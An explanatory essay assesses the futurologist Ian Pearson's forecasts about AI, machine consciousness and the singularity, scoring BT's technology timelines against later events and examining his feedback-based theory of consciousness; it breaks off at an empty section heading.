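# Ian Pearson's predictions about artificial intelligence, machine consciousness and the singularity

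## Who is Ian Pearson, and how reliable is his method of forecasting?

Ian Pearson is a British futurologist. He forecast technical and social change for BT, the company that grew out of Britain's national telephone service, from 1991 to 2007, and has since worked for himself. His forecasts range from smart make-up to a village on the moon, and many concern artificial intelligence (AI). He has predicted when machines will overtake people, become conscious and merge with human minds, and has warned that they could end human dominance.

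The singularity and machine consciousness recur in those forecasts. The singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving machines make further change too fast for people to foresee or direct. Machine consciousness means that a machine has experiences of its own, which is different from being intelligent. Most people believe a mouse feels pain though it cannot play chess, while hardly anyone thinks a chess program that can beat any human player would feel anything if it lost. So a forecast that machines will outthink people could come true without settling whether they are conscious.

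### From missiles to futurology

Pearson graduated in applied mathematics and theoretical physics from Queen's University Belfast in 1981, according to Speakers Den's *Ian Pearson*, a profile by an agency that books him for talks. He spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems, then joined BT Laboratories as a performance analyst and later moved into network design, cybernetics and mobile systems. In an interview with the careers publisher Vault, which a blog reposted as *Ian Pearson, Futurologist* (2018), he recalled discovering in 1991 that he could write about the future all day without his boss sending him back to engineering. He didn't learn that this was a profession until around 1993, when journalists began calling him a futurologist. He preferred the title to "executive engineer" and kept it. By 2007 his interests and BT's had diverged, and he left to run his own small firm, Futurizon.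 He also wrote a blog, Timeguide. The "Dr" before his name seems to come from an honorary degree, which Crisis Response Journal's *Dr Ian Pearson* lists as "DSc(hc)".

His biographies say he invented text messaging. Speakers Den lists it among more than 1,750 inventions, and Quartz's *Ian Pearson* among more than 1,800. The usual history of text messaging doesn't include him. Windows Blog's *thanx v much celebrating 20 years of the humble text message* (2012) credits the idea to Matti Makkonen, a Finnish engineer, in 1984, and the 160-character format to the communications researcher Friedhelm Hillebrand a year later. The engineer Neil Papworth (2012) sent the first message on 3 December 1992, while installing software for the mobile network Vodafone. Pearson was still working on missiles in 1984. He may have had the same idea independently after he moved into telecommunications, but neither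 biography gives a date or document that would put him ahead of Makkonen.

### How BT made and used its timelines

From the early 1990s, BT published several editions of its Technology Timeline, a list of hundreds of possible inventions and events with expected dates. Pearson produced early lists with Peter Cochrane, BT's head of research, and co-edited the 2005 edition with a colleague, Ian Neild. *Technology Timeline* (Pearson, 2000) used similar material to describe life in 2020.

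Much of the content of *2005 BT Technology Timeline* was already in circulation. Neild and Pearson (2005) list as their sources the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and chats with experts. They sorted the entries under eighteen headings, from AI to wearable technology, and gave each entry a band of years. Up to 2020 the bands are five years wide and some overlap (2006–2010, 2008–2012, 2011–2015). After that they are whole decades, running to the 2050s. Wider bands for more distant events are a sensible way to show growing doubt, but Neild and Pearson gave no probabilities.

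Pearson chose the band by judgement. He had spent a decade on computer modelling and found it of limited use for this work, because nobody knows all the variables or equations. He told Vault that he relied instead on common sense, clear logical thinking and the occasional calculation. He spent about a third of his time on reading and research, a third on thinking it through and a third on sharing the results. This may well be a good way to form a view, but outsiders who doubt a date cannot rerun the method, because there is no model to inspect or data series to extend.

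The 2005 edition is also unclear about what an entry asserts. The editors refer in one sentence to "what we are predicting will happen" and write in the next that "We are just saying they are possible". A forecast that an event will happen by 2012 fails if the event doesn't happen by then, but almost nothing could count against a claim that it would only be possible by then. An addendum listed "wild cards", events that might never happen, with the earliest year each could occur. Some of these concerned hostile machines.

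The weaker reading was good enough for workshops. Companies around the world used the list to start brainstorming sessions, and the editors encouraged readers to ask whether each entry was likely, too soon, too late or ludicrous. BT also used it for planning. *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article from about 2000 by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes Cochrane's office keeping a calendar of forecasts up to 2040 for this purpose.

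### The claim of 85%

Pearson has estimated his own accuracy. In a blog post, *The Future is 30 Years Away* (2010), he wrote that an experienced forecaster can get "85-90% of it about right at the ten year horizon", and he gave Vault the same range. BT's announcement of the 2005 edition, *BT’s Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, claims 80–90% accuracy for the first timeline and lists text messages, email spam and web search engines among its successes.

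Neither Pearson nor BT appears to have published a list with each forecast marked right or wrong, or the rules for marking it, so readers can't check the figure or judge how hard the forecasts were. A list with many safe predictions can score highly without much foresight. For example, engineers had been working on text messages since 1984, so a telephone company that predicted them in the early 1990s needed to know little more than its own industry's plans. Techdirt's *Predicting The Future* (2002) complained more broadly that most of Pearson's predictions came from familiar science fiction or extended current talk by a few years.

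The rules for marking forecasts matter just as much. Suppose a forecaster published 25 forecasts in 1995, all for 2005. A strict marker accepts only events that happened as worded and within a year of the date. A second marker allows three years either way. A third also accepts loose matches to the wording, so "most homes have video telephones" passes once shops sell them. A fourth also excludes five of the failures because the forecaster had only called them possible.

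| Marking rule | Right | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As worded, within one year | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| As worded, within three years | 14 | 25 | 56% |
| Three years, loose wording | 17 | 25 | 68% |
| The same, minus five "possibilities" | 17 | 20 | 85% |

The forecasts are identical in every row, and so is what happened.

In January 1995 Cochrane and Pearson published "200 futures for 2020" in a trade journal, *British Telecommunications Engineering*. Cerillion, a telecoms software company, reviewed a selection of the forecasts in *Back to the Future* (2025). Online shopping became normal for many products, as forecast. Cochrane and Pearson expected computers to reach ten trillion operations a second in 2004, and IBM unveiled a machine with a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion in 2001. They also forecast virtual reality in living rooms by 1999, but home systems barely existed then.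 By 2009 they expected "personal numbering", a single identifier that would connect a caller to someone's landline, mobile or email. Britain tried personal numbers beginning with 070, but fraud and high charges damaged their reputation, and the wider idea has still not been realised.

Whether some entries came true depends on how they are read. One predicted that many scattered people would share a virtual space by 2005. Second Life, an online world where users meet as animated figures, opened in 2003, so the forecast came true early if a world on a flat screen counts. If it requires headsets, the better date is 2017, when VRChat launched. Cerillion looks closely at nine dated entries, and on a strict reading only the one about computer speed clearly came true on time. A generous reading could add Second Life, the early question-answering search engine Ask Jeeves and some demonstrations of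 three-dimensional video calls, for four out of nine. Cerillion chose the nine itself, so neither count is a fair score for all 200.

Some forecasts reappeared in later editions with later dates. The 2005 edition again predicts virtual reality scenes in living areas, now for 2011–2015. It gives the same dates for devices that travel through blood vessels under their own power, which the calendar of about 2000 had expected by 2010. Forecasters should revise dates as evidence comes in, but these entries are not marked as revised, so a reader cannot tell a new forecast from one that has already slipped. Forecasts that came true early got more attention. Cochrane told AFCEA that some of the forecasts made five years before had come true and others were about to, well ahead of time, and he concluded that technology was speeding up. By 2010, Pearson thought that information technology was running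 slightly behind schedule.

### How other forecasters have scored

No one seems to have independently scored the BT timelines, so the best available test is how similar forecasters have fared. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and writer on the singularity, is the obvious comparison because his admirers quote almost the same accuracy figure, 86%. That figure is based on 147 predictions, of which 115 were supposedly correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. The programmer Dan Luu scored the list behind that claim and put its accuracy at 7%.

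Luu marks severely, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon, another futurist, 10%. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess predictions from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged the results surprisingly good but found Kurzweil's own assessment of his predictions very inaccurate. The two reviews differ on how accurate Kurzweil is, but both give reason to distrust a forecaster's marks for his own work, including Pearson's 85%.

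Luu also found that the weak forecasters tended to apply a few big ideas to every subject, skip any serious review of their errors and publicize a few correct predictions. The better ones knew one field deeply and learned from their mistakes, although Luu admits to having picked them from memory, which could bias the comparison. Pearson falls between the two groups, because he knew telecommunications from working in it, but the timelines he edited also covered toothpaste, pensions and the ozone hole.

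*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a much larger study, which the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, commissioned from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Bryce's analysts took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents, all looking ten or more years ahead, and established the outcomes of 435. An event had to fall within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it, so a timeline entry for 2011–2015 would fail if the event came in 2016.

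Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or about 35%. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Of the 47 forecasts at exactly ten years, the horizon of Pearson's claim, 16 succeeded, or 34%. These numbers don't measure Pearson's accuracy, because BT's timeline was not in the sample and the documents date from 1964 to 2000. Still, the Open Philanthropy Project chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour. To match Pearson's claim, BT's timeline, which was built on magazines, conversations and common sense, would have had to beat them by about fifty percentage points. It seems more likely that BT graded its forecasts more leniently.

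Accuracy also varied with method in the study. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on asking experts, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND research institute. The 1995 list fits this pattern, though a few entries are limited evidence. The forecast for computer speed held, and speed had been growing steadily for decades, whereas nobody had a trend line for what families would want in their living rooms. Predicted dates for human-level AI look even less reliable. Armstrong and colleagues found them scattered, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and amateurs.

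Pearson gave dates, which is a real merit of his method. Luu could not score John Naisbitt, and could score little of Alvin Toffler, because these celebrated futurists had been too vague, but anyone can tell when a prediction for "2011–2015" is due. Pearson has also admitted errors. In the 2010 post he wrote that bandwidth and AI were progressing more slowly than expected, that mobile phones had far exceeded expectations, and that few people before the mid-1990s had seen how much satellite navigation would matter. A telephone company has to plan networks years before there is demand for them, so even a rough date that people can argue over is useful to it.

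He also acknowledged limits to his foresight. In the same post, he compared futurology to looking through fog, where bright lights are visible from far away but details only from close up. He thought visibility was excellent at ten years and ended at about thirty. Conscious machines were among the bright lights he could see, though they were still several decades away. His 85–90% figure applied to the ten-year range, so it did not cover the dates he gave for conscious machines. He also singled out AI, along with robots and links between brains and machines, as a field where people had imagined far more than engineers could build.

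## When did he expect machines to overtake people, and what happened?

For most of his time at BT, Pearson expected machines to overtake people around 2015. He wrote in *Future Branches on the Human Tree*, an essay from about 1995, that computers "will probably surpass us in intelligence around 2015". People would then be the second smartest beings on Earth, at least for a time.

By 2000 Pearson had dropped the "probably". In his journal paper on life in 2020, he wrote that synthetic intelligence would catch up with people "in overall terms" before 2020, though there would still be a few things that only people could do. He expected machines to develop most new knowledge, and people to have to accept that they did not understand some of it. He made a weaker claim about the machines' legal status, writing that they "may even have legal rights".

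A passage from about the same period, which the programmer Hal Finney (2002) attributed to Pearson in the mailing-list post *Re: New Scientist Note*, explains why he expected such speed. By 2015, computers would match people overall and design their own successors, which would design the next generation "faster and better still", creating the feedback loop behind the singularity. By 2048, computers would be nearing the limits of physics, and a single device could have at least 1,000 million times the capability of a brain. Finney was replying to Charles Hixson (2002), who in *New Scientist Note* had posted a much wilder remark from a magazine debate. In it, Pearson says he has a prototype design for something perhaps "50,000 million times smarter than the human brain", with a target date of 2010. Finney suspected a transcription error. The remark fits none of Pearson's other dates, so it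 would be unfair to hold him to it.

Pearson's forecasts began to include consciousness in May 2005. In *2050*, an interview with David Smith for the *Observer*, he said he thought it was "possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman levels of intelligence before 2020", but added that not everyone agreed. *Excuse Me, I Have To Download*, on the technology site BetaNews, also presented this as a possibility, reporting that a conscious computer "could be available by 2020". Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) turned the possibility into a forecast, reporting that Pearson thinks "we'll see" such computers by then.

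He still made unhedged forecasts about intelligence alone. Silicon Republic reported from a briefing during his BT years that he expected AI to be smarter than humans within ten years. *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (WelshBint, 2006), a user's post on the technology forum Slashdot in September 2006, summarised a new interview in which he again predicted that the first computers as smart as people would arrive in 2015.

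After Pearson left BT, most of the dates he gave were for machine consciousness. Pearson (2009) wrote in *Wisdom received, over and out*, a *Times Higher Education* article, that "it is possible that we could have conscious machines as early as 2020", though regulation might delay them. A year later, in his blog post comparing futurology to looking through fog, he said they were several decades away. In 2016 he told Business Insider that it was very feasible for computers to gain consciousness by 2025, and perhaps by 2020. He thought Google's AI company DeepMind would probably discover the missing pieces. On a conference panel in Dubai in 2018, he spoke about how far AI could surpass people (Arjun Kharpal, *AI will be ‘billions of times’ smarter than humans*).

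The forecasts about intelligence failed. In 2015 the best systems could label photographs and play old video games well, but none could hold a sensible conversation for long. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. The statements about consciousness are harder to judge, because Pearson mostly called machine consciousness possible and there is no agreed test for it.

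He also held on to 2015 for too long. He first gave that date twenty years ahead and still held to it in 2006, when his predictions for earlier years were already slipping. Finney noted that Pearson's earlier lists had included AI doctors by 2001 and robot talk-show hosts by 2003, and judged that only about a third of the forecasts for 2002–2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations. The BT calendar that AFCEA described in about 2000 had computers writing their own software within five years. The 2005 edition of the timeline moved a similar entry back by about a decade, to 2013–2017, yet both lists have machine knowledge overtaking human knowledge by 2020.

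### The other dates in BT's timeline

In August 2005, three months after the *Observer* interview, Neild and Pearson published a timeline with much later dates. It puts "Robots physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s and robots with "strong AI" in the 2040s. However, its addendum of wild cards gives 2015 as the earliest year for self-aware machine intelligence and for computers and robots to become superior to humans.

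A careful reading resolves some of this conflict. The addendum gives 2015 only as the earliest possible date, which is consistent with the 2030s in the main list. The main entry also requires robots to be physically superior, which may take longer than mental superiority. The *Observer* remark, like the addendum, was about what was possible.

That reading doesn't apply to the 2015 forecasts, though. In 1995, 2000 and 2006, Pearson gave a date by which he expected computers to match or pass people, and didn't suggest it was only the earliest conceivable one. The timeline also had two editors and many sources, so it may never have represented a single consistent view. In 2005, a reader looking for Pearson's best estimate could have found 2015, 2020 or the 2030s.

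### The PlayStation and the brain

Pearson illustrated the 2005 forecast with Sony's newly announced PlayStation 3, telling Smith that it was "1 per cent as powerful as a human brain" and that the PlayStation 5 would probably equal one. AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) says that the PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as the model it replaced, and that Pearson extrapolated his forecasts from the rate at which computers were improving.

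Suppose each new console had repeated that 35-fold gain:

- PlayStation 3: 1% of a brain
- PlayStation 4: 1% × 35 = 35% of a brain
- PlayStation 5: 35% × 35 = 1,225%, or about 12 brains

By this arithmetic, Pearson was being cautious, because each console needed to be only ten times as powerful as the last for the PlayStation 5 to match the power of a human brain.

The real consoles improved more slowly than that. In 2005 Sony rated the PlayStation 3's main processor at 218 billion calculations a second, 35 times the PlayStation 2's 6.2 billion, and the whole machine at 2 trillion. The PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020 with a graphics chip rated at 10.28 trillion. That is 47 times the lower PlayStation 3 figure and about five times the higher one, so on Pearson's scale the console has either 47% or about 5% of a brain's power. The 47% is too generous, because it compares the PlayStation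 5's graphics chip with only the PlayStation 3's main processor. Peak ratings are a rough guide in any case, since the PlayStation 4 was rated at 1.84 trillion, less than Sony had claimed for the PlayStation 3.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are even less certain. If 218 billion calculations a second is 1% of a brain's capacity, a whole brain performs about 22 trillion, and if 2 trillion is 1%, it performs 200 trillion. IBM's BlueGene, the fastest computer when Smith wrote, ran at 70.72 trillion, which equals about three brains on the first estimate and about a third of one on the second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) treated anything from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion as plausible.

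A better estimate of the brain's speed would still not have given Pearson a date. BlueGene could only run the programs it was given, and nobody in 2005 knew how to write a program that thinks. Cochrane, Pearson's own head of research, had made a similar point when he told AFCEA that a laptop had far more processing power than an ant but that the ant was smarter, which he put down mainly to its richer senses. In the comments under WelshBint's post, David Stein argued that the obstacle was a "woefully primitive understanding" of parts of intelligence such as creativity and the association of memories, and that running the AI models of 2006 on faster machines could never overcome it.

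Stein was right that speed was not enough, but researchers did not have to explain creativity first. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and many of the abilities he listed emerged in some form. This took both computing power and better methods, so a trend line for hardware shows only part of the progress. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take a PlayStation 5 about 300,000 years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the company's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

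### Ten years late, then very fast

The timeline's narrower entries are easier to judge than "superior to humans". The table lists eleven that concern AI or the computers and robots it would need. An entry counts as late if the event happened after the predicted date range, even if the event only loosely matches the entry.

| Entry in the 2005 timeline | Band | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
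| Chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from humans | 2006–2010 | Late: about 2025, in short chats |
| Supercomputer as fast as a human brain | 2006–2010 | No way to judge: estimates of the brain vary too widely |
| AI passes GCSE, then A level (English school exams at 16 and 18) | 2008–2012, 2011–2015 | Late: about 2023, on comparable exams |
| Supercomputer faster than one exaflop (a million trillion calculations a second) | 2011–2015 | Late: 2022, the American machine Frontier |
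| Computers write most of their own software | 2013–2017 | Late: true of the leading AI laboratories by 2026 |
| Fully auto-piloted cars | 2016–2020 | On time: Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2016–2020 | No way to judge: no agreed measure |
| Electronic life form given basic rights | 2016–2020 | Not yet |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | Not yet |
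| Androids form 10% of the population | 2016–2020 | Not yet |
| AI awarded a Nobel Prize | 2020s | Not yet, with three years left |

Several of these marks are open to argument. The best evidence on the chatbots is an experiment in Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to pick the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This doesn't establish that 95% of people would fail in a longer conversation.

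On a generous reading, some entries marked "not yet" could also count as early successes. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a publicity event and brought no clear rights. Albania's prime minister named an AI system as a minister in 2025, but it has no seat in parliament. Part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of the people behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI program for predicting protein structures.

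The four late predictions came true roughly seven to fifteen years after the end of their predicted date ranges. Most of those still unfulfilled require more than machine intelligence. For example, a parliament would have to change its rules to seat an AI, and someone would have to build and sell millions of androids.

The timeline is also wrong about the pace of progress once it began. Pearson and Neild imagined an AI climbing the educational ladder, with school exams around 2010, a degree in 2013–2017, a master's in 2016–2020 and a PhD in the 2020s. Pearson had also told the BBC that the first robot to pass its GCSEs would do so by 2010, according to Jane Wakefield's *Peering into the future* (2002). AI passed school exams more than a decade late, but the later stages followed almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-4 earned top marks in several American school exams in 2023. By October 2026 the company's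 models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in their subject. An AI Nobel Prize in the 2020s now seems more plausible than an AI GCSE did in 2012, although the prize would probably still go to people.

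The 2000 paper's prediction that people would not understand some of the new knowledge has also begun to look sensible. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video of an author explaining the work. But Pearson expected machines to produce most new knowledge by 2020, and they do not yet do so. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, a large saving that still leaves most of the working week to people.

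### The objection about meaning

Greg Michaelson (2009) replied to Pearson's 2009 article in *Tongue-tied 2*, a letter to *Times Higher Education*. He pointed out that the writer Arthur C. Clarke had predicted in 1962 that AI would arrive by the mid-1990s, and that it was still nowhere near. He argued that machines lacked "real-world semantics", a grasp of what words refer to that would let them build rich models of reality as people do. He wanted research on the meaning of ordinary language to have the same international priority as the Human Genome Project. The letter also overstated Pearson's claim, presenting it as a claim that exponential progress "will deliver" conscious machines by 2020, when Pearson had called this possible.

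Michaelson was right about the date but wrong about the remedy. No such project took place, and language models learned to use language anyway, by predicting the next word across vast amounts of text. In the process, they pick up enough about the world to answer questions about situations nobody has described before. Pearson was also wrong about how the breakthrough would come, since he expected it from reverse engineering the brain, with sensors fine enough to measure signals from different parts of a single cell.

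Whether the models have semantics in Michaelson's sense is still disputed. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because nothing in the text connects words to things. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The network formed an internal picture of the board, and when they altered that picture, its predicted moves changed to match. Othello is a simple game, and the result doesn't settle what a chatbot understands, but it shows that a machine can build a model of a situation from symbols alone. Michaelson's objection has lost most of its force as a practical barrier to intelligent machines.

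### Too early then, too late now

Pearson expected too much too soon, but recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

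These findings don't vindicate Pearson. Todd looked at forecasts for the next year or so, made when language models were already improving quickly, whereas Pearson was predicting ten or twenty years ahead, when nobody had a working method. If progress is flat for a long time and then rises suddenly, a forecaster who predicts steady progress will be too high at first and too low later.

How early Pearson was depends on when machines do overtake people, and current forecasts differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, Pearson's date of 2015 was about twelve years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts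 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, which would make Pearson more than thirty years early.

The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before the year's biggest mathematical results, and Todd's scores suggest that such panels have underestimated the pace of progress. The earlier dates therefore seem more credible, at least for work done on a computer. The 2005 timeline's date of the 2030s is still a reasonable guess for robots that surpass people in both body and mind, and it has held up better than the dates Pearson gave to journalists.

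## How did he think a machine could become conscious, and why did he call it dangerous?

In May 2005 Pearson told reporters that "Consciousness is just another sense, effectively", and that he was trying to design it on a computer, according to AFP. BetaNews quoted him as saying that BT was "already looking at how you might structure" a conscious machine. He explained the design more fully in *Biomimetic insights for machine consciousness*, a post for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. The foundation's *Advisory Board* lists him as a member. The post probably dates from after 2012, because it treats deep neural networks as the normal way to build AI.

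"Biomimetic" means copying nature. Pearson wrote that he had lectured on machine consciousness hundreds of times without ever making slides that explained his ideas properly. He also warned, "I may be talking nonsense of course".

### Sensing the sensing

Pearson starts from the fact that nature already makes conscious machines, namely people, out of neurons. He accepts that networks of artificial neurons can be extremely intelligent but denies that they can be conscious, so he looks for something that brains have and these networks lack.

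Pearson thought a machine could become conscious mainly through feedback. In a feedback network, some of the output returns as input, whereas in a feed-forward network signals pass only from input to output. Suppose an artificial neuron adds half of its last output to whatever comes in, and a single flash of light reaches it with a strength of 1. Its output is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Without the loop, its output would be 1 and then 0, so the loop gives the neuron a brief memory of the flash.

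Pearson thinks that large groups of neurons in the brain use loops like this, and that the memory gives them time to "sense the sensing process as it happens". While the trace of the flash lasts, the brain can register that it is detecting light. He believes this can explain consciousness, which fits his 2005 remark.

He also thinks it matters that neurons are analogue, meaning that their signals vary continuously, while a digital computer processes numbers in separate steps, a point he credits to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He thinks a digital machine could only simulate the process that an analogue one would carry out in real time. He concludes that no "digital algorithmic neural network" can become conscious, but that researchers who took up feedback could have conscious machines "in no time". Later in the post he is less sure about the hardware, calling Moravec only "probably right"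 that the networks need to be analogue.

### Feedback is easy to find

Pearson blames back-propagation for leading researchers astray, but back-propagation is a training method that also works on networks with loops. After each mistake, the training program works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, then adjusts it. Engineers had trained networks with loops this way for decades. *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, described an influential network of this kind. Google put such networks into its translation service in 2016, and few people thought the service was conscious.

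Language models are a harder case. Most of them run feed-forward each time they produce a word or part of a word. The program then adds that piece to the text and runs the network again, and the network can also draw on stored results from its earlier runs. Earlier activity therefore affects later activity, and a model that reasons at length before answering can write thousands of words of notes and correct its own mistakes. But no signal returns to an earlier layer during a single run, while in a brain the loops operate continuously among the neurons. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), treated the lack of such loops as a serious objection to consciousness in the models of the time, though one that engineers might overcome. Pearson's view of these models is unclear, because no comment by him on those released since 2022 has come to light.

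Feedback is also too common to explain consciousness by itself. A microphone held too close to its loudspeaker picks up its own amplified output, and the loop repeats until the system howls. This system is analogue, works in real time and senses the results of its own sensing, but nobody thinks it has experiences. Pearson could reply that a brain has vast numbers of loops and that they do something subtler than repeat a signal. That may well be true, but consciousness would then depend on how the loops are organised, and he gives no rule for telling which kinds of organisation produce it. Even with such a rule, he would need to explain why a system that monitors its own sensing should feel anything.

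### Does the hardware matter?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, so pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away. On this view, a digital network that did everything a conscious analogue network does would also be conscious. In a thought experiment that supports this view, a surgeon replaces one of a patient's neurons with a chip that sends the same signals at the same times, then replaces another, until only chips remain. The patient behaves normally and reports the same feelings throughout, so it is hard to say when consciousness would have disappeared.

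Moravec only partly supports Pearson here. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a robot surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer by a similar method and presented the patient as surviving. Pearson himself forecast that people would copy their minds into computers by 2050. If Pearson's theory is right, though, a copy on a digital machine might talk just like the dead person but feel nothing.

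His point about real time has better support. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree and that functionalists have tended to ignore time. What a brain does can depend on how long processes take and which ones happen together. In an interview with The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano called timing a universal property of neural circuits. So a digital copy that gives the same answers as a brain but at a different speed may not be doing the same thing.

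But a digital machine can be fast enough to keep up with continuous signals. A neuron fires at most several hundred times a second, while a modern chip takes billions of steps. Digital noise-cancelling headphones, for example, measure a sound and produce its opposite quickly enough to cancel it at the ear. Pearson needs another reason why continuous signals matter, and he doesn't give one in his post.

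Milinkovic and Aru argue in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* that the kind of computation matters for consciousness. They point to the brain's energy limits, its electric fields and the processing inside the branches of single neurons. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Seth's view would support Pearson's doubts about digital networks but count against his remedy, because analogue circuits with feedback are not alive.

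### Support from theories of consciousness

Pearson's emphasis on feedback resembles recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed from studies of vision. Lamme argues that the brain can recognise an object from a first sweep of signals through its visual areas, but that a person consciously sees the object only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested the role of these return signals in *Fast Backprojections from the Motion to the Primary Visual Area Necessary for Visual Awareness* (2001). They used a magnetic pulse to stimulate the brain area that handles motion, which made people see moving flashes. A second pulse to the primary visual area a few hundredths of a second later, about when the return signal should have arrived, disrupted the flashes. This is good evidence that people need feedback for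 that experience, but it doesn't show that feedback would be enough in a machine, or that the machine would have to be analogue.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory comes closer to Pearson's full position. It assigns each physical system a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much its parts affect one another as a whole. A purely feed-forward network has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. Φ depends on the physical machine, not the program, so an ordinary digital computer would have little or no consciousness even while it simulated a brain perfectly. The theory doesn't require analogue signals, though, so a digital chip could be conscious if its physical wiring contained the right loops.

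This support has serious problems. In *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014) showed that a large but simple network of logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a brain. Tononi accepted that such a system would be conscious, which many people found absurd. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a study of 256 people that tested the theory against a rival. They did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that the theory's supporters predicted, though the rival also failed some of its tests.

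In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised another objection that applies to Pearson as much as to Tononi. An engineer can convert a feedback network into a larger feed-forward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In the flash example, the feed-forward network would store the last few inputs and add them together with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If each network controlled a robot, the two robots would give identical answers to every question about their feelings, so no test of behaviour could show that feedback made one conscious and the other not.

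Experts still disagree widely about whether AI is conscious. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believed it had become so. A papal encyclical the same year denied that AI has an inner life, and the writer Cameron Berg objected that the science is too unsettled for such confidence (*Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*). In a 2025 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviewed the leading theories and found that none of them takes us far. He expects that "we will not know in time" whether such machines are conscious, and that society will have to decide how to treat them before anyone can tell.

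Pearson's best-supported claim is that consciousness is distinct from intelligence. Neuroscientists generally agree that intelligence can operate without consciousness, according to Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025). He was also right that digital networks could become extremely intelligent without the hardware change he wanted.

His theory is hard to reconcile with what he told Business Insider in 2016, that by 2020 DeepMind's computer "could be superhuman and could be conscious". DeepMind trained its networks by back-propagation and ran them on digital chips, so by the reasoning in the post they could not have been conscious. He did say that the company still had things to discover, and he may have meant analogue feedback. In that case he was expecting DeepMind to change both its networks and its hardware within four years. The 2005 timeline had forecast analogue co-processors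 in personal computers for 2011–2015, but they had not become normal by 2016. Or he may have changed his mind between the interview and the post.

### Frightened aircraft

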